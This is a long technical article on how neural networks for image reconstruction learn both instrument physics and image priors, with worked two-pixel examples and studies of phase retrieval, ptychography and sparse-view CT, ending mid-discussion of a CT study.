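# Learned image priors in reconstruction networks: the physics, the dataset, and results on unfamiliar images

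## Why reconstructing an image requires assumptions about images

Many instruments record measurements that must be turned into an image by a computation called image reconstruction. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner picks up radio signals from the body, a computed tomography (CT) scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam gets through from each of many directions, and some microscopes record only the brightness of scattered light. For a long time engineers wrote the computation by hand, starting from the physics of the instrument. In the past decade, many have turned to neural networks that learn it from examples (Wang, Czarske and Situ, 2025, *Deep learning for computational imaging*).

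A reconstruction network can learn from its examples both how to undo the measurement process, which is the same whatever is in the scanner, and what the training images usually look like. Both improve results on images like the training images, so a good score on those images does not distinguish between them. Tests on unfamiliar images do, and the mathematics of measurement explains why.

### Measurements that fit many images

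Write the pixel values of an image as one long list x, and the recorded measurements as another list y. For a large class of instruments the two obey

y = Ax + noise,

where A is a table of numbers (a matrix) that gives the contribution of every pixel to every reading. A is the forward model: the rule, usually known physics, that turns an image into what the instrument records. Reconstruction runs the other way, from y back to x.

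In MRI, each reading measures the strength of one striped pattern, with a certain spacing and direction, in the slice being scanned. The inverse Fourier transform computes the image from the complete set of readings. But taking readings is slow and patients move, so many scans skip most of the readings, as *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) explains. A slice of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values. A scan at fourfold acceleration takes a quarter of the readings, 16,384, and records nothing about the other 49,152 patterns.

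Adding any mixture z of the skipped patterns to the true image x leaves the readings unchanged, because A(x + z) = Ax + Az, and Az is zero. All such z together form the null space of A. Infinitely many images therefore fit the data equally well, as Tachella and Davies (2026) point out in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, and taking the same readings more carefully cannot show which image is the true one. In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) widen the definition of the null space to include patterns that the instrument registers too faintly to distinguish from noise. They use the split between this wider null space and the rest of the image to map false structure in reconstructions.

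Every method involves a guess about the skipped readings. Software can set them to zero and apply the standard formula, but zero is also a guess, and usually a wrong one, so the resulting image has blurring and ghosts that are not in the body.

### Priors written by hand and priors learned from images

Whatever a method assumes about images before it sees the measurements is its prior. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data. The probability of an image x, given readings y, is proportional to

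(probability of reading y if the image were x) × (prior probability of x).

The result is the posterior, the probability of each possible image given the measurements and the prior. The left factor, the likelihood, describes the physics of the measurement and its noise. It is the same for images that differ only within the null space, so the prior alone determines their relative probabilities.

For a long time people wrote priors by hand. A well-known one is total variation (TV), which adds up the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels and favours images with a small sum, that is, flat regions with few edges. The algorithm looks for the image x that minimises

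‖Ax − y‖² + λ × TV(x).

The left term measures data consistency, the agreement between the recorded readings and those that x would have produced. λ sets the weight of the prior relative to this term. Heckel and colleagues note that minimizing the sum amounts to finding the most probable image under the posterior, if the penalty is read as the negative logarithm of a prior.

A learned prior comes from training images instead, and it can be much more specific. Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems*, compare it with sparsity, the assumption that a few coefficients are enough to describe an image. Sparsity holds for nearly all natural images, whereas a network trained on brain scans represents little else, so it can reconstruct them from fewer measurements or more accurately. Scarlett and colleagues also survey untrained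 networks whose architecture alone acts as a prior by favouring natural-looking images.

Researchers usually state the gain in one of two measures of error. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between reconstructed and true pixel values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity in decibels, relative to the largest possible pixel value:

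PSNR = 20 log₁₀(peak / RMSE).

A higher PSNR is better, and a gain of 6 dB halves the RMSE. Tachella and Davies report about this much advantage over TV for learned methods in accelerated MRI. The gain is large, but PSNR is calculated from the error averaged over all pixels. A 256-by-256 image that is perfect except for a false spot, five pixels square and half as bright as the peak, has an excellent PSNR of about 40 dB, but a radiologist might still take the spot for a lesion.

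### What training with squared error aims at

Better training would not remove the prior from a reconstruction network, because the prior follows from what the network is trained to do. When a network is trained on pairs of a true image x and its measurements y, training adjusts it to make its output as close as possible to x on average, usually measured by squared error.

Consider all the training images that would produce the same readings y. The network receives only y, so it has to give the same answer for all of them. Look at a single pixel, call the answer a, and let m be the average value of that pixel over these images. Then

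average of (x − a)² = (m − a)² + average of (x − m)².

Only the term (m − a)² depends on the answer, and it is zero when a = m. The same holds for every pixel and every y. The best output is therefore the conditional mean, which is the average of all images that fit the measurements, weighted by how likely each is in the training data. Tachella and Davies state the result for a sufficiently flexible network with enough examples, so it describes the ideal that training approaches. However, if half the training images that fit the measurements have a bright spot in some place and half do not, the average has a half-bright spot there, which none of those images contains.

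A different training goal changes what the network outputs, but the probabilities behind that output still come from the training images. Training with absolute error leads to the median of each pixel instead of its mean. A generative network that draws one image at random from the posterior shows either a full spot or none, instead of the half-bright spot.

*How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (Heilenkötter, 2025) compares two ways of training an invertible network, which can run in both directions, on the same pairs of images and measurements. When the network learns to predict measurements from images, the ideal solution is the forward model A, which doesn't depend on the statistics of the images. When it learns to predict images from measurements, the ideal solution is the conditional mean, which does depend on them. The first network therefore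 learns only the physics, while the second also learns a prior. The first handles noisy data badly when inverted, because it has learned nothing about what an image should look like.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness values shifted and scaled so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. In the training images, the two values follow a joint bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with correlation 0.9. The instrument measures the first pixel exactly and doesn't measure the second. The null space then consists of all images whose first pixel is zero.

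Guessing the unmeasured pixel as c times the first pixel gives a mean squared error of 1 − 1.8c + c², which is smallest at c = 0.9, where it equals 0.19. For Gaussian images no other rule does better, so 0.9 times the first pixel is the conditional mean. Always guessing zero gives an error of 1, so using the prior removes about four fifths of the error. *Model Adaptation for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (Gilton, Ongie and Willett, 2020) similarly describes the trained part of a reconstruction network as implicitly containing a map from the measured components of an image to the missing ones.

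Now keep the rule and change the images. If the correlation in the new images is r, the error becomes 1.81 − 1.8r.

| Correlation in the new images | Learned rule (0.9 × first pixel) | Total variation (copy the first pixel) | Always guess zero | Best rule for these images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1.81 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.9 | 3.43 | 3.80 | 1 | 0.19 |

The learned rule has a smaller error than a guess of zero when r is above 0.45, and a larger one when r is below that. At r = −0.9 the second pixel is just as predictable as in training, but the rule's error is 18 times as large, which lowers PSNR by 12.6 dB.

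With one exact reading, TV copies the first pixel into the second, since that makes the difference between them zero. This does slightly worse than the learned rule in every row of the table, so writing a prior by hand does not by itself make it safe. TV's advantage is that it relies on neighbouring pixels being alike, which is true of almost any picture, whether of a knee or a galaxy. The finer regularities in a set of knee scans may hold only for knees.

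The mistake cannot be detected from the data. For the image (1, −1), the learned rule returns (1, 0.9), which would have produced exactly the reading that the instrument recorded, even though its second pixel is wrong by 1.9.

More data helps, to a degree that depends on its quality. Let the instrument also take a noisy reading of the second pixel, and let that reading happen to come out at −1. The training images lead one to expect 0.9, with variance 0.19. Write s for the variance of the noise. The conditional mean is then

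(0.9 × s − 1 × 0.19) / (s + 0.19),

a special case of a formula that the lecture notes *Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems* (2018) derive for Gaussian images and noise. With s = 0.01 the estimate is −0.905, close to the truth. With s = 0.19 the reading is exactly as uncertain as the prior, and the estimate is −0.05, a compromise that resembles neither. With no reading it is 0.9 again.

Also, according to the notes, the spread of the posterior in the Gaussian case does not depend on the values of the readings. At s = 0.19, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.31, while the estimate is off by 0.95. An error bar computed from the wrong prior is wrong too, and it does not show that this image is unusual.

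### When the prior drops out and when it decides

*Data Assimilation and Inverse Problems* also shows, for the Gaussian case, when the prior stops mattering. If there are at least as many readings as unknowns and the null space contains only the zero image, then as the noise shrinks, the posterior converges to the single best-fitting image, which does not depend on the prior. With fewer readings than unknowns, the posterior stays spread out in every direction of the null space, however precise the readings become. In the fourfold MRI scan above, the null space has 49,152 dimensions, and a better receiver would not reduce the spread in any of them.

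The Gaussian prior gives every image some probability, however small, but some priors give certain images zero probability, and no data can then make those images probable. In an example from the same notes, the unknown is a single number that the prior confines to the range from −1 to 1. If the instrument reads 3, the most probable value is 1, no matter how exact the instrument is. A network trained only on healthy anatomy might come close to having such a prior.

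Real problems lie between these limits. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer, 2026) orders them by how much the plausible images that fit the same data can differ. In a low-dose CT scan from all angles, every part of the image affects the measurements, and the prior mostly suppresses noise. In accelerated MRI, or CT from a few evenly spread views, the null space is large, but in effect only one plausible image fits. In CT from a limited range of angles, or a photograph with a block cut out, several quite different plausible images fit, and the method has to pick one. As noise decreases, the prior has less influence on the result, except in the last group. Which group a problem belongs to depends on which images count as plausible. For an accelerated brain scan, that means it depends on the range of brains considered.

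An experiment with handwritten digits shows that the effect of a prior depends on the amount of data. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) applied a prior learned from images of the digit 0 to simulated CT with few views. The prior also helped on other digits, which corresponds to the region above 0.45 in the two-pixel example, but it helped much more on zeros, especially as the number of views fell. The study also tests whether an image is unfamiliar, without needing the true image, by repeating the reconstruction with different random sets of angles. The results agree with one another for zeros but vary more for unfamiliar digits, most clearly when there are the fewest views.

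### Three causes of failure on new data

Test images are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training images, and out-of-distribution otherwise. A distribution shift is a difference between the images or scans used in training and those encountered later. Such shifts are hard to avoid because training needs true images, and Tachella and Davies observe that where these exist, somebody has in a sense already solved the problem. Where they don't exist, people train on simulations, related objects, or images from longer scans, all of which differ somewhat from the real target. A drop in quality after a shift can have three causes, which call for different remedies.

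One error comes from using the wrong prior to fill in missing information. This is the error of 3.43 in the table, and even a perfect network makes it. Taking more measurements reduces it, but adding training images from the same source does not. *Per-Bundle Statistical Limits and Learned-Prior Inversion in Multiplexed X-ray Imaging* (2026) reports a case from X-ray imaging. A network trained on a narrow set of test objects had learned that one of the values it had to recover was nearly always high. On a different dataset, it applied this assumption to X-ray paths through air and lung, and in part of the test its errors were 2 to 20 times those of a baseline. The study concludes that a narrow prior that does not match is worse than none, as in the two lower rows of the table.

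Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, show that changing the network cannot entirely remove this cause. A hallucination is structure in a reconstruction that comes from the prior and is absent from the object. In the two-pixel case, the images (1, 0.9) and (1, −0.9) give the same reading, so any method that returns one answer is wrong by at least 0.9 on one of them. Iagaru and colleagues prove more generally that a method can wrongly insert a detail only if that detail is almost invisible in the measurements, and that any method that fits the data and gives only a narrow range of answers will wrongly insert some small details.

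The network may also have learned the mapping accurately only near its training images, even when the measurements determine the image completely. *Bayesian view on the training of invertible residual networks* (2023) shows that a network of limited flexibility approximates the conditional mean, weighting each possible measurement by how often the training data produce it. Measurements that never occur in training get no weight, so training does not constrain the output there. In the two-pixel example, suppose the first pixel always lay between −2 and 2 in training. A flexible network could follow the line 0.9 × x closely in that range and output anything at 5. Extra readings of the same object do not fix this, but it helps to use more varied training images or to build the physics into the network so that the network doesn't have to learn it.

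Finally, the forward model may change while the images stay the same. If the instrument starts to record twice the first pixel without the network being adjusted, the network will reconstruct the image (1, 0.9) as (2, 1.8), so even the measured pixel is wrong. MRI scanners differ in their coils, sampling patterns and degree of acceleration. Gilton and colleagues note that a network trained for sixfold acceleration may need retraining for fourfold, although the fourfold scan contains more data. *Training Adaptive Reconstruction Networks for Blind Inverse Problems* (2022) shows theoretically that training on one forward model gives no guarantee for another, while training on a range of them leads to the best estimator for nearly every model in that range.

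Thomsen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards reconstructing experimental sparse-view X-ray CT data with diffusion models*, separated the effects of a wrong prior from those of a wrong forward model in one experiment. They cut ellipses into a plastic plate to imitate a standard simulated test image of a head, and scanned the plate. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step and can serve as learned priors. The team trained one only on variations of the standard image, one only on variations of the plate, and one on a mixture of both.

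A prior trained on the wrong design failed badly. The mixed prior worked on all the test data, and on simulated scans of the plate's design it beat the specialised prior by about 5 dB when there were more than five views. In the two-pixel example, a network trained on a mixture of correlations 0.9 and −0.9 would only learn to guess zero. A real image contains many more clues about which family it belongs to, which may be part of why the broader training did so little harm here.

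To isolate the effect of the forward model, Thomsen and colleagues compared real measurements of the plate with measurements simulated from a full reconstruction of the same plate. With 24 views and a strong, constant weight on data consistency, PSNR was 26.8 dB on the simulated data and 14.1 dB on the real data. The strong weight hurt the reconstruction from real data because those data did not match the assumed physics exactly. Decreasing the weight during the reconstruction raised PSNR on the real data to 25.7 dB.

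### Three designs

Networks differ in where they keep the physics and the prior. An end-to-end network trains on pairs of measurements and true images and outputs the image directly. AUTOMAP, an early example described by Heckel and colleagues, had no built-in forward model and learned to invert MRI readings from data. More often, a fixed formula first turns the readings into a crude image, and the network cleans it up. The physics and the prior are in the same weights, so this design is open to all three failures.

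An unrolled network is an end-to-end network whose layers alternate learned corrections with steps that use the forward model. A typical layer computes

new x = x − η Aᵀ(Ax − y) + CNN(x).

Ax − y is the mismatch between the predicted and the recorded readings, Aᵀ (the transpose of A) maps that mismatch back into the image, η is a step size, and CNN is a small trained network that removes noise and artefacts. The physics step reduces what the network has to learn and keeps the measured part of the image consistent with the readings. It cannot change the image's null-space component, because any image of the form Aᵀ(…) is at right angles to every z with Az = 0. If the starting image is Aᵀy, as is common, the null-space component of the final image comes entirely from the network. When the scanner changes, replacing A with the new forward model does not always help, because the network learned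 its corrections with the old one. Gilton and colleagues show the artefacts that can result.

The third design trains a network only to remove noise from images, without modelling any instrument. A reconstruction algorithm then alternates between this plug-in denoiser and a data-consistency step. Diffusion models, such as those that Thomsen and colleagues used, can also serve as the denoiser. Because the forward model stays outside the network, one denoiser can work with many scanners. Its prior still comes from images, and a denoiser trained on too few of them may memorise them. Heckel and colleagues report that the best entries in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a public contest in accelerated MRI, were all trained end to end, so at that time the more flexible plug-in denoisers were somewhat less accurate on familiar scans.

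## Phase retrieval: one network trained on photographs or on handwritten digits

A living cell in water hardly dims the light that passes through it, but it delays that light, more so where the cell is thick or dense. This delay is called the phase, and a map of it shows the cell's structure without dye. Cameras record only brightness, so software has to compute the phase, a task called phase retrieval. The measurements here nearly determine the image, so in principle a network could reconstruct it with hardly any prior. To test whether this happens in practice, a group at MIT trained one copy of a network on photographs and another on handwritten digits, and the two copies behaved very differently.

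### What a camera without a lens records

In the simplest arrangement a laser beam passes through the object and travels a distance z to a bare camera chip. Parts of the wave with different delays interfere on the way and produce fringes. Deng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *On the interplay between physical and content priors in deep learning*, write the forward model as

g = |exp(if) ∗ exp(iπ(x² + y²)/λz)|².

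Here f is the phase delay at each point of the object, exp(if) is the light wave just behind it, and λ is the wavelength. The convolution ∗ describes how each point of the wave spreads into rings as the wave travels. Squaring the magnitude gives the brightness g and discards the phase.

This does not have the form y = Ax, but it comes close when the delays are small. Then exp(if) is roughly 1 + if, a strong undisturbed wave plus a weak one proportional to f. The interference between the two is linear in f, and the terms in f² are small enough to drop. Under this weak-object approximation, each striped pattern in the object turns up in the recording with the same spacing but a different strength:

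G(u, v) ≈ δ(u, v) + 2 sin(πλz(u² + v²)) F(u, v).

F(u, v) is the strength of the pattern with u stripes per millimetre in one direction and v in the other, G is the same quantity for the recording, and δ is the uniform brightness of the undisturbed beam. The sine is the weak-object transfer function. It starts at zero for very broad variations, then oscillates between 1 and −1, faster as the stripes become finer. Light and dark stripes are swapped in the recording where the function is negative, and stripes do not appear where it crosses zero, at the nulls.

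With the 633-nanometre laser of the MIT experiments and a distance of 100 mm, the first null lies at about 4 stripes per millimetre. Vertical stripes pass 39 nulls before they reach 25 per millimetre, the finest that pixels of 0.02 mm can represent. The null space is therefore thin, consisting of patterns close to these nulls and the overall phase level. Very broad variations are also nearly lost, since a pattern with a period of 2 mm has a sine of only about 0.05. The recording contains the rest of the object with some signs reversed, so inverting the physics mostly means correcting the signs, which requires no knowledge of cells or faces.

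### The 2017 claim that a network had learned the physics

Sinha, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Lensless computational imaging through deep learning*, showed experimentally that a network can learn this computation from examples. They displayed 10,000 pictures on a liquid-crystal device that delays light instead of dimming it, and recorded the diffraction pattern of each. Their Phase Extraction Neural Network (PhENN) learned to reconstruct each picture from its pattern without being given a formula for the optics. They trained some versions only on faces and others on ImageNet, a large public collection of varied photographs.

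Both kinds of network also reconstructed handwritten digits, Arabic and Chinese characters, and other pictures unlike their training images. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with an older learning method that, after training on faces, reconstructed a pair of scissors as something like a face. They conclude that PhENN had learned a model of the physics, or "at the very least a generalizable mapping of low-level textures".

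These two readings are close. The optics treats every part of the picture alike and multiplies stripes of each spacing by a fixed factor, so a texture mapping that is right for every spacing already inverts the physics. It was still unclear whether PhENN's mapping was right for every spacing, and how far that depended on the training images. Sinha and colleagues trained on faces and photographs, which both have many shades of grey and detail all over the frame, and not on anything as narrow as digits.

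They also argue that the network had learned a general model because it coped when the camera moved moderately away from the training distance. Tolerance to the wrong distance is a poor sign of learned physics, because the transfer function depends on z and an accurate inverse for one distance is wrong at another. In *Deep learning phase recovery*, Wang and Lam (2024) trained the same network on simulated patterns in two ways. One was the usual supervised training on pairs. The other used the forward model to calculate the pattern that the network's output would produce, and reduced the mismatch with the actual pattern, so it needed no true images. When they moved the camera after training, the network trained through the forward model was more sensitive to the change than the supervised one.

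### The same network with two training sets

Deng and colleagues trained PhENN once on ImageNet and once on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested both versions on new images from each set, on layouts of computer chips, and on faces. They kept the phase delays below 0.1π radians so that the weak-object approximation would hold. They scored each reconstruction by its Pearson correlation with the true image, which is 1 when the two match apart from overall brightness and contrast. The table gives average correlations for simulated patterns at 100 mm and for patterns recorded in the laboratory at 150 mm.

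| Test images | Simulated, trained on ImageNet | Simulated, trained on MNIST | Experiment, trained on ImageNet | Experiment, trained on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.932 | 0.578 | 0.908 | 0.645 |
| MNIST digits | 0.964 | 0.9998 | 0.956 | 0.986 |
| Chip layouts | 0.942 | 0.866 | 0.833 | 0.736 |
| Faces | 0.969 | 0.758 | 0.951 | 0.805 |

The square of the correlation between a reconstruction and the true image is the share of the variation in the true image that the reconstruction accounts for. On simulated photographs, that share was about 87% after training on photographs and 33% after training on digits. The digit-trained network's correlation also varied widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.213.

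The ranking reverses on digits, so a network used only for digits is better trained on them. In simulation, the digit-trained network left about 0.04% of the variation unexplained, against 7% for the photograph-trained one. Digits are a few bright strokes on black, which makes them easier to reconstruct for a network that has learned to expect such images. The advantage was smaller in the experiment, at roughly 3% against 9%.

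The same assumption damaged reconstructions of other images. The digit-trained network made photographs and faces sparse and nearly binary, both in simulation and in the laboratory. Chip layouts suffered less, probably because they too consist of flat regions with sharp edges. The photograph-trained network still did better on chips, though its score on them fell from 0.942 in simulation to 0.833 in the experiment. Deng and colleagues got 0.911 in a further simulation at 150 mm, so the longer distance explains less than a third of the drop. The rest presumably comes from the real optics.

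The photograph-trained network recovered most of each picture from the same patterns, so the patterns contained information that the digit-trained network had not learned to use. A wrong guess about missing information therefore cannot be the main cause of the digit-trained network's failure. This kind of failure on unfamiliar images can happen even when the measurements determine the image completely. Wang and Lam have evidence that networks trained on photographs also leave information unused. Without any training images, they adjusted a network with random initial weights until the pattern calculated from its output matched a single measured pattern. This took 800 seconds per image and reached an average of 25.6 dB on photographs. The supervised network, trained on 10,000 photographs, took 0.02 seconds and reached 19.9 dB, nearly twice the error.

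Wang and Lam also nearly repeated the MIT comparison, adding faces as a third training set. Networks trained on faces or photographs did well on all three kinds of image, while those trained on digits reproduced the broad layout of faces and photographs but missed the detail. So the training images do not have to cover many subjects, since faces are a single subject but contain many greys and textures.

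Training through the forward model recovered more detail in the digit-trained case, though not all of it. The forward model was exact, but the network was trained only on patterns from digits. A network trained this way on photographs or faces also left larger errors in the plain backgrounds of digits than a supervised one, as expected from the near-zero sine for broad variations. When Wang and Lam added distortions from imperfect optics to the patterns, the supervised network removed them, because the true images it was trained on had none. The network trained through the forward model reproduced them as part of the object, because the forward model does not separate the two.

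### Two tests of whether the network inverts the propagation

Correlations show that one network generalises better, but they do not show that it does so by inverting the optics. Deng and colleagues devised two tests for this. For the first they took 100 test images, 25 from each of the four sources, divided the Fourier transform of each recorded pattern by that of the network's output, and averaged:

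learned transfer function = average of (G − δ) / F̂.

F̂ is the transform of the phase that the network returned. If that phase is correct, the ratio reproduces the sine curve, including its changes of sign. The ratio followed the theoretical curve far more closely for the photograph-trained network than for the digit-trained one. The digit-trained network's values were so far from the curve that Deng and colleagues cropped the plot at −3 and 3. Even for the photograph-trained network, the mismatch grew at high spatial frequencies (fine stripes).

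The learned transfer function in effect measures reconstruction error at each frequency, because any correct output gives the right curve, however the network arrived at it. It is still useful because it can be compared with a theoretical curve and shows which frequencies have errors. But it is an average of ratios, so if a network leaves out some frequency almost entirely, F̂ is near zero there and one image can dominate the result. This may explain some of the extreme values from the digit-trained network.

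The other test uses a star of 50 light and 50 dark spokes. The spokes narrow towards the centre, and at certain radii their spacing crosses a null of the transfer function. Light and dark swap there, so the spokes look broken in the recorded pattern, with each ring shifted by half a period against the next. A program that only sharpened edges would leave the spokes broken. To repair them, a network has to reverse the sign of the contrast at the right spacings.

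In the laboratory, the photograph-trained network joined the spokes up again and the digit-trained network did not. I would be surprised if memorised photographs

 alone could produce this repair, since the breaks come from the propagation and not from anything in the pictures. It is one object and one pair of networks, but it is better evidence than the correlations, because it checks for an error that only the physics explains. Near the centre of the star, where the spokes are finest, the photograph-trained network also lost much of the detail.

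### Why photographs are a poor source of fine detail

Li and Barbastathis (2018), in *Spectral pre-modulation of training examples enhances the spatial resolution*, had already traced this weakness to the training images. They found that the power in their 10,000 ImageNet training pictures falls roughly with the square of the spatial frequency, so stripes ten times as fine have about a hundredth of the power.

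Under a Gaussian prior, even the best possible reconstruction weakens patterns that vary little in the training images. If a component has variance p in those images and the noise has variance s, the conditional mean is the reading multiplied by p/(p + s). With s = 0.01, a broad pattern with p = 1 keeps 99% of its strength, while one ten times as fine, with p = 0.01, keeps half. Li and Barbastathis suspect that common frequencies also crowd out rare ones during training, so the network in effect learns to suppress fine detail even further.

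They tested resolution with pairs of dots. The ImageNet-trained network could separate dots 6 pixels apart but not 5. They then applied spectral pre-modulation, multiplying the Fourier transform of every training picture by √(u² + v²) to flatten the average spectrum. They recorded new diffraction patterns for the altered pictures and trained again. The new network separated dots 3 pixels apart in unaltered test patterns.

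Li and Barbastathis also applied the same filter to the output of the original network, and the detail did not come back. Amplifying the fine stripes should have recovered something if the network had only weakened them, so it had probably discarded them. The network trained on the altered set did better, but it amplified noise near edges because it had learned from pictures that all had exaggerated edges. Deng and colleagues add that overall quality suffers, and they left this remedy out of their own comparison so that the training set would be the only difference. They mention a later method that processes low and high frequencies separately and then recombines them.

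The photograph-trained network also has a prior. It is broad and favours soft detail, but it does not suit every object. *prNet* (2025) reports that phase-retrieval methods such as prDeep, whose prior comes only from natural images, did significantly worse on unnatural images.

### Does pixel entropy explain the difference?

Deng and colleagues explain the gap between the two training sets with Shannon entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For an image with 256 grey levels it is

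H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the fraction of pixels at each level. H is 0 for a blank image and 8 bits if all levels are equally common. Over 10,000 images from each set, the mean was 7.19 bits for ImageNet and 1.07 for MNIST, whose digits are almost pure black and white.

A network trained only on blank images can reach a perfect score by always returning a blank image, without learning any physics. If every pixel is instead independent and equally likely to have any value, the images have no patterns to memorise, and the network can reduce its error only by learning the physics. Training on higher-entropy images should therefore lead to a weaker prior and better-learned physics.

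But the formula counts grey levels and ignores where they are. Shuffling the pixels of every ImageNet photograph leaves the mean entropy at 7.19 bits, although it destroys every edge and texture and flattens the spectrum. A smooth ramp from black to white, with one column of pixels for each of the 256 levels, has exactly 8 bits, the maximum. A training set of 10,000 copies of that ramp would score higher than ImageNet, yet a network could master it by returning the ramp every time. The second extreme case depends on the pixels being independent, which a histogram of grey levels does not measure.

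The evidence is also thin. Deng and colleagues trained on only two datasets and used chip layouts and faces only for testing. The two training sets differ in entropy, but also in sparsity, sharpness, spectrum, and how much of the frame they fill, so comparing them can't separate the effect of entropy from the effects of these other properties.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined some of these properties separately in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Deep Learning*, using a different optical problem. They displayed digits or faces, scattered the light through ground glass, and trained a network to recover the picture from the speckle. As in phase retrieval, a network trained on faces could reconstruct digits, but one trained on digits could not reconstruct faces. They added up 10,000 digits and found that the pixels near the border were black in all of them. Enlarging the digits to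 fill the frame improved the scores on faces, though the faces remained unrecognisable. Multiplying the enlarged digits by a ripple of varying brightness, which gave them intermediate greys, made facial features appear in the reconstructions. The results improved further as the range of greys widened.

Entropy depends on an image's grey levels but not on the position of its lit pixels. Even the face-trained network failed when Zhang and colleagues moved the test pictures outside the region used in training. Position probably matters more behind ground glass, which scrambles the light from each point differently, than in free space, where light propagates the same way everywhere. *Physics-Guided Dataset Homogeneity Unlocks Universal Deep Learning* (2026), a later paper from the same group, attributes such failures mainly to uneven spatial coverage in the training data, and again reports that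 a network trained on modified digits reconstructed faces.

### Training images made for the purpose

If coverage matters most, synthetic patterns might work better than any collection of pictures. Muminov, Perry and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Toward simple, generalizable neural networks with universal training for low-SWaP hybrid vision*, using three "universal training sets": random patterns, plain stripes, and shapes with edges and curves derived from optical vortices, light waves whose phase winds around a point. Their network had no hidden layers and received two diffraction patterns of each small image, recorded through two different masks.

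After training on 20,000 synthetic patterns, the network could reconstruct digits, clothing and small photographs. The vortex shapes generally gave the lowest error and the stripes the highest, even though stripes can in principle be added up to make any image. Training on the random set, which is close to the ideal case in the entropy argument, was unreliable with fewer than 2,000 patterns. In a deliberately noisy experiment, the network learned from the vortex shapes but not from the random patterns.

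Muminov and colleagues use another kind of entropy, which depends on how the pixels are arranged. Any image is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one row profile and one column profile, and the singular values are the weights in that sum. Putting the normalised weights into Shannon's formula gives the SVD-entropy, which is low for an image that a few patterns can build and high for random noise. The vortex set had lower SVD-entropy than the random set, and training on it was more reliable. This shows that the least predictable images are not necessarily the best ones to train on, particularly when there is noise, but it does not directly refute Deng and colleagues, because the measure, the optics and the network are all different.

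In X-ray ptychography, a focused beam, the probe, steps across a sample in overlapping spots, and a detector records a diffraction pattern at each. In *Towards generalizable deep ptychography neural networks*, Vong, Henke and colleagues (2025) combined measured probes with computer-generated objects and trained a network through the forward model. They compared four kinds of object: overlapping shapes known as dead leaves, blurred white noise, semi-transparent polygons, and a smooth texture called simplex noise. Networks trained on the first three worked about equally well on real samples, though these objects look very different. The network trained on simplex noise, which lacks the finer frequencies, recovered only coarse structure in a circuit sample.

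Training on synthetic objects could give better results than training on real data. One network was trained on measurements of a single test pattern, and another on synthetic objects with the same probe. On the circuit sample, which was in neither training set, the network trained on synthetic objects scored 0.56 and the other 0.51 on a measure of agreement across spatial frequencies. Varied objects were not enough on their own, because a supervised network with the same architecture and synthetic data transferred poorly, and every version failed when the probe came from a different instrument. Adding the right probe to the training set restored the quality, and one network could handle four dissimilar probes.

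The follow-up, *Contrast-invariant deep ptychography neural networks* (Vong, Henke and colleagues, 2026), contains the clearest counterexample to the idea that more entropy is better. A sample both weakens and delays X-rays, so each pixel of the object is a complex number with a real and an imaginary part. For one training set, the team drew the two parts independently and uniformly, which makes pixel values as unpredictable as possible, and the resulting network produced almost no phase contrast. In real materials the two parts are strongly correlated, and the contrast returned when the team drew them together from the distribution found in a real sample. The network also worked on other samples from the same instrument, so the correlations apparently need to be realistic but don't have to match the target exactly.

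The same correlations worked about equally well with overlapping polygons and with filtered noise. Vong and colleagues do not determine which properties of the synthetic objects matter most.

Tests on unfamiliar images have become broader. In *Learned optical compression for single-pixel quantitative phase imaging* (2026), the simulated training images are digits, clothing and organ scans, and the tests include two datasets kept out of that training, handwritten characters and blood cells. The blood cells are the harder test because the characters resemble the digits. Such tests can show that training on a mixture of images carries over to new ones, which MRI researchers also need to know when they choose training scans, but they cannot show which property of the mixture is responsible.

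## Sparse-view CT: whether a network inverts the scan at all

In lensless phase retrieval, the recording contains nearly all the information about the object, and the digit-trained network failed because it had not learned to use that information. A CT scan with few views records far less. Taking fewer views lowers the patient's X-ray dose, and by 2020 several groups had claimed that convolutional networks could solve the resulting reconstruction problem. In *Do CNNs solve the CT inverse problem?*, Sidky, Lorente and colleagues (2020) tested this claim under conditions that favour a network, with noiseless simulated scans, thousands of perfect training images, and test images from the same generator as the training images.

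They say a method "solves" the problem only if it turns the exact readings of an image back into that image, apart from numerical error, rather than into one that merely looks right.

### How 128 views can determine an image

The simulated scanner takes 128 views of a slice through the breast, evenly spaced around a circle. In each view, 512 detector elements record how much the tissue along a straight line weakens the beam, which is effectively a sum over the pixels on that line. This gives 128 × 512 = 65,536 readings for an image with 512 × 512 = 262,144 unknown pixels, so the null space has at least 196,608 dimensions.

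The scan alone therefore does not determine the image, but these images have a sparse gradient, meaning that brightness changes at only a few pixels, and this makes up for the missing readings. Each image is a disc of fat, 16 cm across, with a rim of skin and randomly shaped glandular tissue. Fat weakens the beam by 0.194 per cm and the other two tissues by 0.233 per cm, so brightness changes only at the borders between them. In each of the 4,000 generated slices, at most 12,053 pixels (4.6% of the image) lie on a border.

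Suppose two images of this kind both fit the readings. Their difference lies in the null space, and it can change only where one of them changes, which is at no more than 24,106 pixels, or 9% of the picture. If every pattern in the null space changes at more pixels than that, only one image with a sparse gradient fits the data. That condition is plausible, because a pattern that cancels out along the lines of 128 views tends to ripple over a wide area. But Sidky and colleagues point out that the proofs of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few readings, do not cover the line sums of CT. The evidence has to come from trials in which software reconstructs known images.

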